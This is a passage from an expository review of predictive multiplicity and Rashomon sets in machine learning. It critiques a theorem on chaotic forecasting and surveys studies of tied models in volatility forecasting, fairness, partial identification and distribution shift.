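where β is a positive constant that depends on how quickly the tolerance grows. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two models that are both near-optimal one step ahead and whose forecasts differ by a small δ.
2. Because the system is chaotic, the gap between their forecasts grows like δ·exp(λk).
3. The difference between the two models' losses is at least some positive constant times their average squared gap.
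4. Two models in the same set can't have very different losses. So if the tolerance grows more slowly than the squared gap, fewer and fewer pairs can both stay in the set.

Step 3 is false. Suppose one model forecasts 40, another forecasts 60 and the outcome is 50. The squared gap is 400, but both models have a squared error of 100, so the difference between their losses is zero. In general, for forecasts f and g and an outcome y,

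(f − y)² − (g − y)² = (f − g)(f + g − 2y)

The difference between the two losses is zero whenever the outcome lies halfway between the forecasts, however far apart they are. Albini and colleagues use such a pair, with equal losses and opposite errors, to show that two models can reach their limit. If step 3 were true, models with equal losses would have to make identical predictions, and there would be no predictive multiplicity among them.

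Step 2 also has problems. The states of a chaotic system stay within a bounded region, so the gap between two realistic forecasts can't grow exponentially forever. Kale and colleagues themselves report that disagreement levels off at long horizons. Their description of chaos also applies to two starting states that follow the same equations, whereas two trained models may handle long horizons differently. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the long-run average once it can't do better. If many models do this, their forecasts converge and their losses become nearly equal, so more models might fall within a fixed tolerance at long horizons than at short ones.

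The simulations don't fix the problem with the theorem. Kale and colleagues trained 1,080 versions of a reservoir computer, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only its output layer is trained. They report smaller Rashomon sets at longer forecast horizons and under stronger chaos. For example, in a standard artificial model of the atmosphere, the set for forecasts 20 steps ahead fell from 142 models under weak chaos to 14 under strong chaos.

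However, their tolerance varies with the horizon. It depends on the difference between the best and worst candidates' losses at each horizon, and it includes a term that grows exponentially with k. They also tuned its parameters to keep between 10 and 100 models in the set at every horizon. If the tuning had worked perfectly, no set could have been less than a tenth the size of another, regardless of how the system behaved. It evidently did not, since one set has 142 models and others have fewer than ten. The reported sizes therefore depend on the tuning as well as on chaos. A better test would fix the tolerance in advance, for instance at 5% of the best loss at each horizon, and count the models again.

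### Better decisions without the theorem

Kale and colleagues also tried choosing the near-optimal model whose forecasts led to decisions with the best results on validation data, measured, for example, by penalties for misjudging wind power. The table shows the improvement over the model with the lowest validation error.

| Task | Average of the near-optimal models | Model chosen by usefulness |
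|---|---|---|
| Wind power, 6 hours ahead | 8.2% | 18.4% |
| Wind power, 24 hours ahead | 11.3% | 27.2% |
| Traffic, 30 minutes ahead | 6.7% | 21.3% |
| Traffic, 60 minutes ahead | 9.8% | 31.7% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 7.5% | 22.8% |
| Weather, 5 days ahead | 12.1% | 34.1% |

These gains of 18% to 34% don't depend on the theorem, because choosing a model this way works whether or not the set shrinks. The method plausibly helps when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. But the procedure treats each forecast as certain, so the winning model may simply be one that errs in the less harmful direction. As the earlier shop example showed, adding a constant to another model's forecasts can then do even better. Kale and colleagues don't include that comparison. Their appendix also puts the gain for wind power forecasts made six hours ahead at about 8% instead of 18.4%, so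 the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Tied forecasts of share-price volatility

The path of forecasts over time matters even when each forecast looks only one day ahead, because a user acts on a new forecast each day. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, studied forecasts of how much the share prices of large American companies would move the next day. They combined four types of neural network with three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times and tested them on 564,795 observations.

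The average errors of the 12 combinations were very close, between 0.575 and 0.591 on a normalised scale. Only seven of the 66 pairs differed significantly. Since that doesn't prove that the other 59 were equally accurate, Cortesi and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which can provide evidence that a difference is smaller than a stated margin. With a margin of 0.005, or just under 1% of the error, 31 pairs passed, but none passed with a margin of 0.001.

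A simpler model, a linear regression on average volatility over several past periods, had an error of 0.567, lower than the networks' average error in any of the 12 combinations. If near-optimal meant having an error within 1% of the regression's, none of these averages would qualify, but all of them would at 5%.

Cortesi and colleagues tested how much the choice of optimizer, which many developers make by default, affects networks' forecasts. They gave networks of the same type the same starting weights and order of training data, and changed only the optimizer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this moved the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than changing the random seed did with either optimizer alone.

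The gaps were fairly small, at 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error. The identity behind averaging implies that combining even the most different pair would lower mean squared error by only about 0.7%.

Small gaps can still change what an investor does. Cortesi and colleagues ranked the shares by forecast volatility each day and formed a portfolio from each fifth of the ranking. Two networks of the same type gave portfolios with almost the same return for their risk (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411). But following the first meant replacing 16.3% of the portfolio each day, compared with 10.5% for the second. Over 252 trading days, the extra trading adds up to almost 15 times the portfolio's value. If trading costs 0.05% of the amount traded, an investor following the first network pays an extra 0.7% or so of the portfolio's value per year. The investor couldn't have seen this difference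 in the test error, which doesn't depend on how much a model's ranking of the shares changes from day to day.

This comparison covers 2000 to 2024, which includes the data used to fit the networks, and its returns are before trading costs. So it doesn't show which of the tied models would have made more money, though it is good evidence that they can require very different amounts of trading.

Hibbeln, Kopp and Urban (2026) studied multiplicity in forecasts of the recovery rate, the share of a defaulted debt that creditors get back. Albini and colleagues place this study and the volatility study at the horizon-wise level because neither compares whole forecast paths.

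### Before swapping one model for another

A forecaster who wants to replace one model with another that has the same average error can check fairly cheaply whether the change matters:

1. Decide which feature of the forecast people act on. It may be the height of the peak, the week in which admissions start to fall, the total for the month or the amount of change from one day's forecast to the next.
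2. Compare the models' losses at the horizons that matter for that decision. Use an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, and allow for the fact that forecasts issued on consecutive days cover mostly the same period.
3. Compute the chosen feature from both models' forecasts on every past date, and count how often they would have led to different decisions.
4. On those dates, check which model was right about the feature.
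5. Retrain the current model with a few new random seeds and repeat the count. If its own copies conflict with it as often as the new model does, the swap is no more arbitrary than an ordinary retraining.

Suppose a hospital opens an extra ward in the week when a model expects admissions to peak. On 100 past dates, far enough apart to treat as independent, models A and B predicted different peak weeks 40 times. A was right on 22 of these dates, B on 15 and neither on three. If the models were equally accurate, the difference between their numbers of correct forecasts would have a standard deviation of about six, so A's lead of seven is only weak evidence that it is better. The hospital has no strong reason to prefer either model, but on 40% of dates its choice would change the week in which the ward opens. If the models had disagreed only once or twice, the hospital could use whichever was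 cheaper to run.

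## Whether better data would end the disagreement

Whether more seasons of data would help a hospital choose between two flu models depends on why the models are tied. Parikh divides the causes into three groups. Statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes, and they fade as data accumulate. Structural causes, such as unrecorded variables, remain however many cases are added. Procedural causes are the modeller's choices, such as random seeds, stopping training early or restricting the model class.

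### One tie of each kind

Suppose rule A misdiagnoses 20% of patients, rule B misdiagnoses 22%, and the two disagree on 10% of patients. In a test on 400 patients, the measured gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so about three in four such tests would find no significant difference, leaving a statistical tie. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is 0.3 points, and practically every test would show that A is better. But a fixed tolerance of three points would still keep both rules in the Rashomon set, so Parikh's claim that statistical multiplicity vanishes with enough data holds only if the tolerance shrinks too.

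More cases of the same kind would not break a structural tie. Suppose half of the released prisoners with a certain record return to prison. One model predicts that they will all return, and another predicts that none will. Each is wrong about half the group, and adding a million cases would not change that. If the people who return are mostly those without a job, and nobody recorded employment, then recording it would break the tie. Models that predict probabilities could also agree, because the best forecast from the existing records is 50% for everyone in the group, but that forecast would not distinguish those who will return from those who won't.

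Parikh also counts problems with many equally good optima as structural. Neural networks always have them. If we swap two units in a layer along with their connections, the weights change but the predictions don't, so a layer of ten units has 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. These duplicates are harmless. Networks that really differ may also predict much the same thing, for a reason given in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*. The average of two networks of size n is itself a network of size 2n. If both networks have a mean squared error within ε of the best for their size, it follows that

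mean squared gap between their predictions ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

where R(n) is the lowest error for size n. Suppose doubling the size lowers the best error from 0.200 to 0.198, and both networks are within 0.001 of 0.200. The mean squared gap is then at most 0.012, so a typical gap is at most about 0.11. A developer can estimate this limit by training larger networks and checking whether the error still falls. The limit applies only to cases like those in the training data.

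The regression with two highly correlated predictors can produce a procedural tie. It has a single best model, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, approaches it by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a step size of 0.25, a run that starts from weights of 1 and 0 reaches 0.80 and 0.20 after 100 steps, while one that starts from 0 and 1 reaches 0.20 and 0.80. Both losses are within 0.002 of the minimum, so a modeller who stops here has two near-optimal models that rely on different predictors. After 1,000 steps on the same data, both runs have practically reached 0.5 and 0.5.

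Restricting the model class can also create ties that more data won't break. In the example of 100 points with two yes-or-no features, four linear classifiers tie at 75% accuracy, and they would still tie with a million points in the same proportions. A decision tree with four leaves gets every point right.

### Partial identification

Econometricians have a theory of ties between models that would remain even with unlimited data. They call a quantity partially identified if even knowing the observable data perfectly would narrow it only to a range.

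Suppose half of a hospital's patients take a drug. Of those who take it, 80% recover, compared with 40% of the others. The records don't include how ill the patients were at the start. Two models explain the same records:

| | Model A: the drug works | Model B: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients who took it | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among patients who didn't | 40% | 40% |
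| Recovery if everyone took it | 80% | 60% |
| Recovery if nobody took it | 40% | 60% |

In model B, doctors gave the drug to healthier patients, who would have recovered just as often without it. Each record has the same probability under both models, so the models have the same loss at any sample size.

Other effects are also possible. If everyone took the drug, the patients who now take it would contribute 40 points to the overall recovery rate. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the rate would lie between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, the rate without the drug would lie between 20% and 70%. The drug's effect could be anywhere from −30 to +70 points. More records would make the 80% and 40% more precise, but the range would stay 100 points wide. A trial that assigned the drug at random to 100 of 200 patients would easily distinguish A from B, because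 A predicts a difference of 40 points between the groups, B predicts none, and the standard error would be about seven points.

Parikh argues that such a range is a Rashomon set for the whole population with a tolerance of zero. The connection is useful because econometricians and biostatisticians already have methods for working with such ranges, such as sensitivity analysis, which shows how a conclusion changes as one assumes a stronger influence from an unrecorded variable. But as long as doctors prescribe the drug as before, A and B make identical predictions for every patient, so ambiguity is zero and there is no predictive multiplicity in the usual sense. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the hospital changed its policy.

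### From noise to larger Rashomon ratios

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads analysts toward model classes in which a larger share of the models is near-optimal. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes losses more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, it is wrong on 26%. The variance of its loss on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
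2. Higher variance makes training data a worse guide to new data. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the two losses, and this limit rises with the variance.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they validate their models, so they switch to a simpler class. When the team added noise to four data sets, cross-validation (repeatedly testing on parts of the data left out of training) favoured shallower decision trees.
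4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio. Across 19 data sets, the measured ratios fell as trees became deeper or linear models used more predictors. The team also proves this for fully grown trees, under assumptions about the predictors and the leaves.

The third step rests on simulated analysts, who always follow cross-validation. The fourth concerns the share of models in a class that are good, and a large share of a small class can still be few models. The argument therefore supports looking for a simple model when outcomes are noisy, but it doesn't show that noise makes good models conflict.

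Semenova and colleagues ran another experiment that is more relevant to conflict because it kept the model class fixed. They reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets and listed the near-optimal trees of depth four each time. On average, noise increased both the number of trees and the number of distinct prediction patterns. The average disagreement between patterns also tended to rise, though it stayed about the same on two of the noisiest data sets. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to disagreement is mostly experimental, since they have no proof that disagreement must rise.

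Some of the growth follows from arithmetic. If chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ, a model's error rate changes from e to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, so the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 25%, a model that was two points worse than the best is now one point worse, which puts it within a one-point tolerance. This happens even with unlimited data, so noise isn't purely a statistical cause when the tolerance is fixed.

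What counts as noise also depends on the available variables. Whether someone reoffends may depend partly on whether they find a job. That part of the outcome looks random if the data don't include employment records. Collecting those records could therefore shrink the Rashomon set in cases where adding more people with the same incomplete records would not.

### Is multiplicity a new kind of uncertainty?

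Bayesian model averaging already accounts for uncertainty about which model is right. Ganesh and colleagues compare this uncertainty with multiplicity by writing both as the entropy of an average prediction. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The average covers every model for Bayesian uncertainty but only the Rashomon set for multiplicity.

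Their formula for multiplicity doesn't separate disagreement from chance, however. It gives the same value to two models that both say 50% and to two that say 0% and 100%. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models fixes this:

| Predictions of two equally weighted models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
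| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0% and 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference is the part due to disagreement, and Rashomon capacity is based on the same quantity. A Bayesian can calculate it too, so multiplicity is not a new source of uncertainty. Multiplicity instead concerns whether someone with the same data and standards could have chosen a model that gives this person a different result. A Bayesian may give the only model that disagrees a weight of 0.1% and nearly ignore it, while ambiguity counts it in full.

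Ganesh and colleagues suggest studying uncertainty when the problem is randomness in the outcome, or when deciding which new cases would be most informative. They recommend studying multiplicity to understand the effects of developers' choices, such as how to clean the data.

Multiplicity also differs from variance, which measures how much predictions change when the same procedure is trained on another sample. With enough distinct cases, least squares has exactly one best model for each sample, so it has no multiplicity at a tolerance of zero. Its predictions can still change a lot between samples. A bank that always uses the same hand-written scoring rule has no variance, even if many equally accurate rules contradict it.

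### Variance and fairness

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured variance for each person by training 101 models on random resamples of the same data. They calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models make the same prediction for a given person. It ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. These figures don't describe a Rashomon set, because the models didn't have to be near-optimal.

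Their remedy is a majority vote that gives no answer when self-consistency falls below 0.75, meaning that more than about 15% of the models disagree with the majority. On an older version of the Adult income data, single forests were wrong 17% of the time. The vote was wrong for 8% of the people it classified and would have been wrong for nearly 40% of the rest. This is good evidence for referring the undecided cases to a reviewer, though almost half of the COMPAS cases would need review.

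Cooper and colleagues also conclude that most differences in error rates between groups nearly disappear once one accounts for variance. The table shows some of these differences, in percentage points. In the last column, each voter is itself a group of many models that vote.

| Data and type of error | Average single model | Vote | Vote of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women and men: wrong "no" | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
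| New York home loans, Hispanic and other applicants: wrong "no" | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, white and non-white defendants: wrong "yes" | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

On the home loans and COMPAS data, the average gap was small from the start, and voting didn't consistently reduce it. The figures for voting also exclude people whose cases the vote left undecided. So the results don't show that voting makes predictions fair, though they do support using more than a handful of models to study fairness. Individual models had very different error rates for the same group, so a researcher who tested only a few could easily find a large gap that other samples would not reproduce.

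### When conditions change

Models that perform equally well on familiar data can perform differently when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

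One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D. The standard formula for the peak share of people infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD). Here are four versions of the model with the same early growth rate of 0.2 per day:

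| Infectious period (D) | Infections per day (β) | Peak share infected at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.70 | 5% |
| 5 days | 0.40 | 15% |
| 10 days | 0.30 | 30% |
| 20 days | 0.25 | 48% |

More accurate counts from the first weeks would hardly distinguish these forecasts, but a small study of how long patients stay infectious would. Epidemiologists use such outside evidence in the models that inform policy. Later counts would also distinguish the forecasts, because the curves separate as fewer people remain susceptible, but the hospital may need the beds before then.

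D'Amour and colleagues found similar ties in neural networks. They trained 50 image networks that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the networks' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

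A study of genetic risk scores built 1,000 models that used different members of groups of highly correlated genetic variants. The models predicted eye pressure about equally well for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for people of other backgrounds. We would expect this from the regression with two correlated predictors if the correlation is weaker in the new population.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, later confirmed that networks trained with different seeds are almost exactly tied on familiar images. From 1,000 training runs, Jordan estimated that true accuracy on new images of the same kind has a standard deviation of only 0.03 points, so most of the variation in accuracy on an ordinary test set was luck. On sketches of the same objects, the standard deviation was 0.26 points. In another experiment with 60,000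 runs, the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other half. These networks still made different predictions despite their similar accuracy. For example, 36% of them classified one particular image correctly.

Ties can also break when a task simply gets longer. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi through five jobs without running out of fuel. A program that checks every possible course of events confirmed that 82 of them behaved identically and always succeeded. Gross and colleagues then gave five of these networks more jobs:

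| Jobs | Chance of success, worst to best network | Average network | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% to 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% to 100% | 42% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% to 23% | 5% | 0% |

The vote was much safer than a random pick for six or seven jobs, but it failed completely at eight, where one network still had some chance of succeeding. Five networks and one simulated task are weak evidence for voting in general, but they provide a clear example of a perfect tie that more tests on five jobs could not have broken.

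Small changes are less of a concern. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that near-optimal models remain near-optimal, within a slightly looser tolerance, after a small shift in the mix of cases. For example, if a new kind of case makes up 1% of the total, the gap between two models' error rates can grow by at most one percentage point. This result gives little reassurance about large changes, such as when every photograph is pixelated or a new virus replaces the old one.

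A forecaster with two flu models that have been equally accurate could fit both without the data from an unusual season, then compare their forecasts for that season. This can show a difference between the models that ten more ordinary seasons would not. The result is useful only if the next unusual season resembles the one left out. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, how well a network handled one kind of image damage was a poor guide to how well it handled another.

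### Matching the response to the cause

If the models tie because the sample is small, it is usually best to combine them, since the top scorer may be ahead by luck. Reconciling them also makes sense once there are enough new cases from the group where their predictions differ.

Reconciliation can't make up for a missing variable. It would give the released prisoners in the earlier example a probability of 50%, which is correct for the group but doesn't help anyone decide who needs support. A person who can ask about employment can judge this better, which favours referring cases for review when a variable is missing. Averaging the two drug models would forecast a recovery rate of 70% if everyone took the drug, but the records give no reason to weight the models equally. The hospital should report the range, choose a policy that is acceptable under both models, or run a trial.

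When models at different optima tie, averaging them is a reasonable default on familiar data. If conditions are likely to change, the forecaster should choose a model by testing the candidates under similar changes, or at least check how the average performs under them.

The modeller has the most control over procedural ties. Training longer or allowing a wider model class may remove them. When the model class is restricted deliberately, as with small trees that staff can read, the modeller can choose among the tied models by simplicity or fairness. When only the seed differs, averaging several runs is better than keeping the one with the best test score. Jordan's results suggest that run will be no more accurate than the others on new cases.

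Most real ties have several causes, and Parikh acknowledges that they are hard to separate. A modeller can still learn something by changing one thing at a time. If disagreement falls when the sample doubles, more data of the same kind are worth collecting. If it falls with longer training, the modeller stopped too early. If neither helps, the modeller probably needs to measure something new.
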